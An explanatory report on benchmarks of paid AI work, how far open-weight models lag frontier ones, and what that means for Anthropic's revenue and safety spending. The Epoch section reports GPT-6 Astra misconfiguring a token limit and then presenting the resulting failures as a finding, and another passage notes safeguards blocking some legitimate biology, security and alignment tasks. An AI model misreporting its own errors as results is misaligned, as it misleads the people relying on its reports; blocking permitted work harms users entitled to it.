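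The Remote Labor Index uses much harder work, 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, which correspond to 38, 20 and 15 projects.

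Fable 5 therefore completed at least 18 projects that Opus 4.8 did not. That is 7.5% of all the projects, but 47% of those that Fable 5 completed. The number may be higher, since Opus 4.8 may have completed some projects that Fable 5 failed. Opus 4.8 was itself close to the frontier, so a much cheaper model would probably have completed fewer projects. By the scores that Anthropic reports for its later models, Fable 5.1 failed at least 57% of the projects that Fable 5.2 completed.

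Even when only a frontier model can do a task, using it isn't always worth the cost. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety let models spend up to $50 on each project, and raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5 because it is more expensive. If every project had used its full budget, Opus would have cost $600 per accepted project and Fable about $950. Fable's 18 additional accepted projects would have cost an extra $1,333 each, more than twice the average price professionals charged. Actual spending was lower, because the organizers chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach. A buyer who could predict which projects suit AI would also spend less on failed attempts.

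### Results on other benchmarks of paid work

AA-Briefcase is a private benchmark from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index. Models work on simulated multi-week projects with thousands of files and produce spreadsheets and presentations. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most and left out others, such as real estate. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and agents have to follow an organization's rules. Agents' Last Exam, from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions.

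The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Kan and colleagues, EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) and besthub.dev's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*.

| Benchmark | Leader | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 56% of marking criteria | Kimi K3 (open), 51% |
| GDPx, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon, best outside OpenAI and Anthropic, 10.9% |
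| ORGWorld, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.6% of workdays | 13 of 18 models, under 20% |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-5.5, 24.0% | Claude Fable 5, 22.0% |

The more expensive model doesn't always perform better. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 cost an average of $15.70 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $3.80. Dividing by the pass rates gives about $71 per success for Fable 5 and $16 for GPT-5.5.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour on average. On GDPx, OpenAI's models scored highest at almost every cost level, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best choice only at the very lowest costs.

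The gap also varies with the kind of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has Kimi K3 almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line (88.3 against 88.8). On FrontierSWE, which uses real software problems, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6. Fable's lead was larger on a version of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional knowledge work, at 92 Elo points. Elo ratings turn pairwise comparisons into a scale on which a lead of d points means winning a share of

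1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 92 points means Fable's work would win about 63% of comparisons. Most of the results in Mozilla's comparison come from the models' own developers, so small differences don't mean much.

Safeguards can also lower a frontier model's score. Fable 5.2 and Astra refuse or block some GDPx tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues think this is probably why Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology. Someone whose legitimate biology work triggers the safeguards may be better off buying a less capable model.

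### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

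In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. The paper counts this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, where the frontier models did best.

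No model could complete any of these tasks, so a strict pass-or-fail standard would count none of them as needing a frontier model. But a draft that meets 65% of the criteria may save an employee hours, while a worse one may take longer to fix than to redo. Companies probably buy a lot of frontier capability for this kind of partial help. An estimate of need based on benchmarks that record only finished jobs would leave it out.

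Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has also partly automated chart-making in its daily work. A buyer would next want to know whether a cheaper model could make the same chart. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

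Even a high score on other benchmarks wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. In most professions, someone first has to work out what the task is.

Grading the work is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that humans accepted. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a company choose between them.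 But a company that used such a judge to decide whether a cheaper model was good enough could accept a lot of bad work.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The lag is usually measured as the time between an open model's release and the day a public closed model first matched its score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

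The lag of open models grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so a lag measured at release is too low for most of the time until the next release. For example, if a new leading open model came out every four months and each started 64 days behind, the lag would average about 125 days. That is close to the average of about four months that Mozilla quotes from Epoch AI's index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag, six to seven months, on cybersecurity tests.

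There is less agreement on whether the lag is shrinking. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Raschka's measure, which uses a different index, still showed a lag of 93 days on 3 December, so the gap had clearly not closed.

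*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. That time halved with each era. Open models could still trail the newest closed model by a steady lag, because closed models keep improving after the first one of an era comes out.

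A model can match a frontier model's benchmark score without being able to do the same work. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 only 130 days behind the frontier when it was released in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 the first open models able to do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

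An open model that matches a closed one may still be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that could run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Roodman and Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, a job that costs $5 would cost about 40 cents a year later (0.53⁴, or about 8% of the original cost). This is a faster fall than Gundlach and colleagues found.

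### Old tests and new ones

A benchmark can no longer separate models once most of them score close to 100%. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index in September for this reason. Developers can also train on published questions, or on very similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its ability.

Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October, and 60% of the new version came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12.

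The gap may have widened because open models' developers had tuned them to the public tests, or because the new tests are harder and better separate the best models from the rest. The index's tests became less public and harder at the same time, so the wider gap doesn't show which matters more. Kimi K3 placed second on AA-Briefcase, whose questions are all private, which suggests that training on test questions isn't the only explanation.

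New benchmarks have the opposite bias, because their designers want to tell the best models apart and so look for tasks that those models fail. On GDPx, the highest score on release day was 12%. When models master a task, the designers remove it, as Epoch did with its chart. Tasks that cheap models do well therefore tend to disappear from the benchmarks people quote. Current benchmarks can measure the gap between cheap and frontier models on hard work, but not how much of a company's work is that hard.

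### Why total need can stay level while each task gets cheaper

The share of work that needs a frontier model depends on both the lag and the pace of progress at the top. Suppose that f(t) is the share of a fixed set of jobs that the best model can do in month t, and that cheaper models can do the same jobs L months later. Then

frontier need = 1 − f(t − L) ÷ f(t)

On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in just under eight months, doubling about every three months. If cheaper models lag the best model by three months, they could do half of what it can, so frontier need would be 50% of the jobs that AI can do. With a six-month lag, it would be 75%. These shares stay constant as long as the best score keeps doubling at that pace, even though each job stops needing a frontier model within months of AI first being able to do it.

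The score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%. If the best model went from doing 80% of the jobs to 90% in three months, and cheaper models lagged it by three months, only 11% of the jobs it can do would need it. For a fixed set of jobs, the need for the best model therefore eventually falls toward zero. It stays high only if people keep finding harder work for AI to do.

This simplified model counts jobs rather than dollars and assumes that cheaper models learn to do the jobs in the same order. The lags come from general indexes, since the Center for AI Safety's published results don't include any current open-weight models. But the simplified model shows how prices can collapse while buyers still need the newest models.

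### Reliability over many steps

Small differences in reliability between models can matter much more in long jobs. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. In October, conversations on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns on agentic keys and 6 on human keys. If each turn is one step, a model that is 99% reliable per step gets through 6 steps 94% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so 99% of the time, so a person chatting might not notice the difference. Over 112 steps, the two models succeed 32% and 89% of the time.

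The ORGWorld results look like this kind of compounding. If one of its workdays took 112 steps, Fable 5.2's score of 69.6% would require about 99.7% reliability per step, and a score of 20% would require about 98.6%. A difference of about one percentage point in per-step reliability would separate the leader from most of the other models.

By this reasoning, agent work should be the last to move to cheaper models. But open-weight models handled 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of November 9, and agents used 79% of tokens in November. Even if all non-agent tokens went to open-weight models, at least about two thirds of agent tokens must have gone to them too. Traffic records don't show whether the jobs succeeded, but few buyers would keep using an agent that failed two times out of three. The assumptions are more likely to be wrong. The table shows how the 32% changes when one assumption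 is changed.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 112 steps at 99%, independent errors, no repair | 32% |
| The agent finds and repairs nine errors in ten | 89% |
| 12 hard steps at 99% and 100 easy ones at 99.99% | 88% |
| Half the jobs take 12 steps and half take 212 | 50% |
| One job in ten has 90% reliability per step, the rest have no errors | 90% |
| Up to three attempts at the whole job, with a test that recognizes success | 69% |

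Coding suits cheap agents because software tests catch many errors and most steps are easy, such as opening a file. If a test can recognize success, the cheaper model can also retry until it passes. It has a 32% chance of success per attempt, compared with 89% for the better model, so it costs less per finished job on average if each attempt costs less than about 36% as much.

Retries help less when a model fails at particular jobs rather than at random. The model in the fifth row of the table would then fail the same one job in ten however often it tried. Checks also miss errors that look like results, such as Astra's mistake with the token limit.

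Repeated runs of the same task measure reliability more directly. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, runs each task in its own benchmark of enterprise software work five times and counts it as reliably solved only if every run passes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* reports that the best agent before Fable 5 met that standard on about half of routine tasks. An agent that passes a single run 87% of the time would pass five in a row only about half the time, so an ordinary benchmark score can make it look much more dependable than it is.

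Task length may not be the main obstacle. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This doesn't disprove that errors compound over an agent's steps, since hours of human work aren't the same as steps for an agent, but it suggests that outside coding, the kind of work matters more than its length.

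Mozilla uses data on task length from METR, a group that tests AI models, to estimate which tasks need closed models. It finds that open models trail by about 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours, neither can do tasks over twelve, and only the tasks in between need closed models. But models succeed only half the time at these lengths, so a buyer who needs 95% reliability might need a closed model for much shorter tasks. The limits have probably also moved, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that such abilities were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

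### Work that no model can do yet

Usage records include only the jobs that people give to models. When no model can do a job, the records may show a few failed attempts, and then the work goes to a person or nobody does it. Fable 5 could not do 84% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5.2 still cannot do 59% of them.

For example, a company might have 100 tasks, of which a cheap model can do 30, a frontier model can do another 10, and employees do the remaining 60. In usage records, the frontier model would account for 25% of the tasks done by AI. If a new frontier model could also do 30 of the employees' tasks and the cheap model stayed the same, the frontier share would rise to 57%, although the company's work hadn't changed. An analyst who used the original 25% to measure the company's need for frontier models would have badly underestimated demand for the new one.

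Not all of this hidden work will turn into demand. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and a more capable future model might cost more too. Some work also needs a person for legal reasons or because the customer wants one.

A company could measure its hidden demand by keeping a list of jobs that models have failed and retrying them with each new release. Epoch's tests do roughly this for one organization. By also running a cheaper model on the list, the company could see when each job first became possible and how long it still needed a frontier model after that.

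## What the share means for the revenue of safety-focused labs

When cheaper models catch up with a frontier model within months, the frontier model's developer has to release a better one or accept lower prices. Anthropic, the best-known safety-focused lab, depends heavily on frontier prices. Its revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of frontier work moved to models at a tenth of the price, frontier income would fall by a third. A lab would make up that loss in just over three months if it grew at the rate Anthropic's revenue did that quarter, but it would need nearly seven years at the rate Ramp recorded for Anthropic in October.

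### Why a safety-focused lab sells frontier models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself, before he co-founded Anthropic, whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". A developer's safeguards determine whether someone can use its model for a cyberattack. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that, because many organizations can build powerful AI, "how" they do it matters enormously.

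The main reason for a careful group to sell frontier models, and not just build them, is to cover their cost. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Donors are unlikely to give that much, so the money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to pay later.

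Selling frontier models may also bring influence. Rivals have reason to copy a successful competitor's safety practices, and governments have reason to consult a company that knows the newest models. Amodei proposes principles for AI legislation in his essay. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. That is consistent with Anthropic having influence, but OpenAI might have taken the same position without Anthropic.

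### The pressure to race

Critics reply that a lab that depends on revenue from frontier models has to stay at the frontier. Anthropic has promised to buy huge amounts of computing power, and Kahn reports that it tells investors "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for it. Customers pay the highest prices only for the best models, so the business that funds safety research also gives the lab a reason to train the next model quickly.

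Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds an even stronger version of this pressure in the share filing. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that a week later the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

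The disagreement depends on what would happen without Anthropic. If its rivals would move just as fast, its presence adds a more careful developer with little loss of time. If competition from Anthropic speeds them up, its safety research has to be worth more than the time lost. Financial accounts can show how strong the commercial pressure is, but they can't settle the disagreement.

### Why the label is disputed

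Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests is weaker than a duty to put reducing AI risk first.

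Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing.

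The best evidence for Anthropic's "safety-focused" label is conduct that cost the company money. *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, since that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal is hard to explain by profit alone, but it concerned what the government may do with AI. A company could hold firm on that and still build more dangerous models too quickly.

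Anthropic also warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. Readers may see these statements as unusually candid or as a reason not to build the technology.

### What Anthropic earns and spends

On October 26, Anthropic filed to sell shares, and a week later it added its third-quarter results to the filing. The table gives the operating result, which leaves out financing effects. The 2024 and 2025 losses come from The Next Web's *Anthropic lost $42bn in 2025 as revenue grew 12-fold, Reuters reports* (2026), and the annual revenues come from IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The rest comes from Rijo. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

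| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | −8.06 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 |

The much larger net losses in headlines, $42 billion for 2025 and $81 billion for the first half of 2026, come mostly from an accounting charge. The charge reflects the rise in value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

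Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Its third-quarter loss came largely from $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at well above its long-term rates, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The figure was about 88 cents a year earlier, calculated from Kahn's growth rate and the revenue reported in PPC Land's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). At 15 cents, Anthropic could cut its prices a long way before losing money on each sale. But research costs don't shrink when customers leave, so most of each lost dollar of revenue comes out of the money available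 for research.

Kahn also reports that the company makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing. In the first half, serving and research computing together cost $12.1 billion, which works out to only about $1.35 of revenue per dollar. The company may be using a later period or a narrower definition.

Anthropic's future costs are much firmer than its future income. Its commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, total $895.4 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and six times the $146.6 billion it has in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay much of its cloud spending regardless of how much it uses, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than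 the company's revenue for that quarter. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

Anthropic warns investors that it might have to reduce token prices, and some reductions have already happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This reduction was still small, at 5% of second-quarter revenue, and higher use added about ten times as much.

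### A few buyers supply most of the money

Anthropic's two largest customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting of a draft prospectus. The draft didn't name the customers, but some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding products. Both already let their users choose models from Anthropic's rivals, so if the guess is right, these customers could move a lot of work away from Anthropic without much effort.

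The two customers' share may have fallen since then, because total revenue has grown so much. In the twelve months to September 2026, Anthropic had about 250 customers who spent more than $10 million, more than 1,900 who spent above $1 million and more than 11,900 who spent above $100,000. These counts don't show how concentrated the revenue is, because if every customer had spent only the minimum for its group, they would together account for about $5 billion of some $35 billion.

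Ramp's data are more informative. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. If that 1% cut their spending by a quarter, the two labs would lose 20% of this revenue, and the other 99% of businesses would have to double their spending to replace it. Most of the heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital funding, so a fall in that funding could lead many of them to cut back at once.

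These buyers also have the most to gain from a router. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, too little to justify testing alternatives, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. Their use can also be careless. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If the story is true, that was about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, and it presumably didn't recur. In the same article, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

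In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by 0.5% and on OpenAI's by 2.1%. At 0.5% a month, spending on Anthropic's tokens would grow by 6% in a year. The data cover only one month and one payment company, and the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 44.8%. Still, the spending figures suggest that growth had slowed sharply from the summer, when Anthropic's total revenue was rising by nearly 14% a month.

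### A lab with no very cheap model

Vercel points out that customers who want to spend less on OpenAI or Google can move to a cheaper model from the same company, while "cutting costs on Anthropic means leaving Anthropic". In July, the average token from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, cost just over two thirds of the gateway's average. That was about four times the price of a token from OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano and eleven times the price of one from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

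A cheap model protects much less revenue than this suggests. If a customer moves a $100 job to a model from the same developer at a tenth of the price, the developer receives only $10. OpenAI's figures for July show the same effect. GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added on the gateway that month, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level.

The larger benefit of offering a cheap model is that customers keep their accounts with the lab and may come back to its frontier model for harder work. An Anthropic customer who wants a very cheap model has to set up access to another developer's, and can then easily try that model on more of their work.

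But customers don't have to leave entirely, because a router can keep sending their hard jobs to Claude. Matan Grinberg, whose company Factory AI sells routing, told Mills that routers also bring frontier models to more users and workloads. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic did keep most of the spending on Vercel's gateway through July. Anthropic also keeps half of the revenue when Fable 5 customers switch to Opus 5, which is half the price.

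### If a third of frontier work moved

Suppose businesses spend $100 on AI, of which $70 goes to frontier models, as in Ramp's October figures. If a third of the frontier work then moves to models that cost a tenth as much, spending on frontier models falls by $23.33, and the same work costs $2.33 on the cheaper models.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 70 | 46.7 |
| Cheaper models | 30 | 32.3 |
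| Total | 100 | 79.0 |
| Frontier share | 70% | 59% |

The frontier share falls by 11 percentage points, but frontier income falls by a third. In general, if a fraction m of frontier work moves and the cheaper models charge a fraction k of the frontier price,

frontier income = 70 × (1 − m)

total spending = 100 − 70 × m × (1 − k)

Frontier income doesn't depend on k. If the replacement needed 2.6 times as many tokens, as GLM-5.2 did in one comparison, total spending would be 82.7 instead of 79.0, but the frontier labs would still lose 23.3. They might lose as much even if no one switched. If they cut prices by a third to keep all the work, they would also be left with 46.7, and they would have to serve 50% more tokens than if they let the work go.

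Frontier income has to grow by m ÷ (1 − m) to return to 70, where m is the share of the work that moves. That means growth of 50% when a third of the work moves and 100% when half does. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Growth in frontier spending | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| 47% a quarter (Anthropic's revenue, third quarter) | just over 3 months |
| 1.65% a month (all AI spending on Ramp, October) | about 2 years |
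| 0.5% a month (spending on Anthropic's tokens on Ramp, October) | nearly 7 years |

These growth rates already include any switching that happened while Ramp and Anthropic recorded them. A low rate may therefore be partly due to switching, in which case using it here counts some of the loss twice.

The amount of new spending needed to restore frontier income also depends on how much of it goes to frontier models. If new spending divides between frontier and cheaper models as it does after the switch, customers have to spend another 39.5 to bring frontier income back to 70. If only a fifth goes to frontier models, they have to spend another 117. The second case is plausible if most of the growth comes from work such as customer support, which may suit cheaper models. Even if customers put all of the 21 they had saved back into AI, in the proportions seen after the switch, frontier labs would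 recover only about half of what they lost.

If Anthropic had lost a third of its revenue in the first half of 2026, a share chosen only for illustration, it would have taken in $5.4 billion less and spent perhaps $0.8 billion less on serving customers. Its operating loss would have grown from $0.7 billion to about $5.3 billion. To avoid that increase, it would have had to cut research computing by nearly half. This calculation somewhat overstates the risk, because some of Anthropic's revenue comes from Haiku and other cheaper models.

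### When holding back is cheap

A low need for frontier models could also benefit safety. If most customers can do their work without the newest model, a lab can withhold that model and keep most of its income.

Suppose a model would bring in a share x of a lab's revenue, and that without it customers would still spend a fraction b of that money on the lab's older models. Withholding the model then costs the lab x(1 − b) of its revenue. In late August, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic. If all those customers had moved to Opus 5 at half the price, Anthropic would have lost about 5.5% of this revenue. If Fable 5 had accounted for half of the spending, the loss would have been 25%.

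This holds only while the older models are better than cheaper ones. At the beginning of December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind Anthropic's best. If Anthropic released nothing new, open models could match its whole range at a fraction of the price by early spring, and other frontier labs would take the customers who needed something better. Catching up would probably take longer than that, because a model can match another's benchmark scores without doing all the same work as well. A lab that paused for a few weeks would lose part of one model's sales, but over a year it could lose most of the income that supports its research.

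Low need for frontier models therefore makes short pauses cheaper and long ones harder to afford. Customers would hardly notice if the newest model came out a year late, but a lab that had signed computing contracts expecting rapid growth would.

### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had called in September for a slowdown in AI development.

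*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

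The delay contradicts part of Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing. In October, he concluded that Anthropic would not pace its development unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own, thirteen days after its *S-1/A-3*, an amended filing that offered 825 million shares but left the price blank. A company that cared only about the share price would have had reason not to delay a model before the shares were priced. But some investors may value a reputation for caution.

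Anthropic hasn't said what the two measures will cost, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. Releasing the next model six weeks late would therefore cost about $0.8 billion in revenue if the model would raise sales by 10%, or about $2.3 billion if it would raise them by 30%. The loss would be larger if customers chose a rival in the meantime and stayed there. It would fall in the period when the model would otherwise have been on sale, so it won't appear in the accounts for the end of 2026.

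If the release pause is short, it should cost less than the suspension of Fable 5 did in June. The suspension took away a model customers had started to use, while the pause leaves everything already on sale available, including Fable 5.2, which was only weeks old. Even after the suspension, Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway dipped only briefly, and its total revenue more than doubled that quarter.

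The delay may not save much money on research either, because Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not it trains a model. It could use the idle chips to serve customers, and so rent less of the expensive short-term computing that contributed to the third-quarter loss.

So far, the November measures fit the idea that labs can afford restraint when little of the demand for AI requires frontier models, but they test it only weakly. Anthropic had a new model on sale and more than $100 billion available when it began them, so a short pause cost it about as little as it could. A stronger test would be a pause that continued after a rival had released a clearly better model and customers had begun to leave.

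Critics also doubt six weeks is long enough to matter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter, he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei says stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

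Revenue from frontier models can pay for the kind of pause Amodei chose, but probably not for the kind Lifland wants. A lab that paused alone for years would lose its customers long before the pause ended. It would lose fewer if an agreement also bound its rivals, although cheaper models could still catch up if the agreement covered only frontier models.

### Whether revenue pays for safety

The commercial case assumes, with little evidence, that a lab with more revenue does more for safety. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing doesn't separate safety work from work that makes models more capable, so it can't show how much of an extra dollar goes to safety.

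Current revenue hasn't limited Anthropic's research, either. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, with revenue of $4.6 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. A fall in revenue wouldn't stop safety research soon, but it could make investors doubt that customers would ever pay for the $895 billion of commitments. Revenue therefore affects safety spending mostly through investors' expectations, which can change faster than sales.

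How a lab divides its budget probably matters more than the size of the budget. Suppose a lab spends 5% of its income on safety, then loses a third of its income. Cutting everything in proportion would reduce safety spending to 3.3% of its original income. Protecting safety work would keep spending at 5%, while treating safety as the easiest thing to cut could reduce it to almost nothing. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that the November measures also include Anthropic moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. This came after Anthropic's growth had slowed, which suggests that a lab can do more for safety without a rise in revenue if its leaders choose to.

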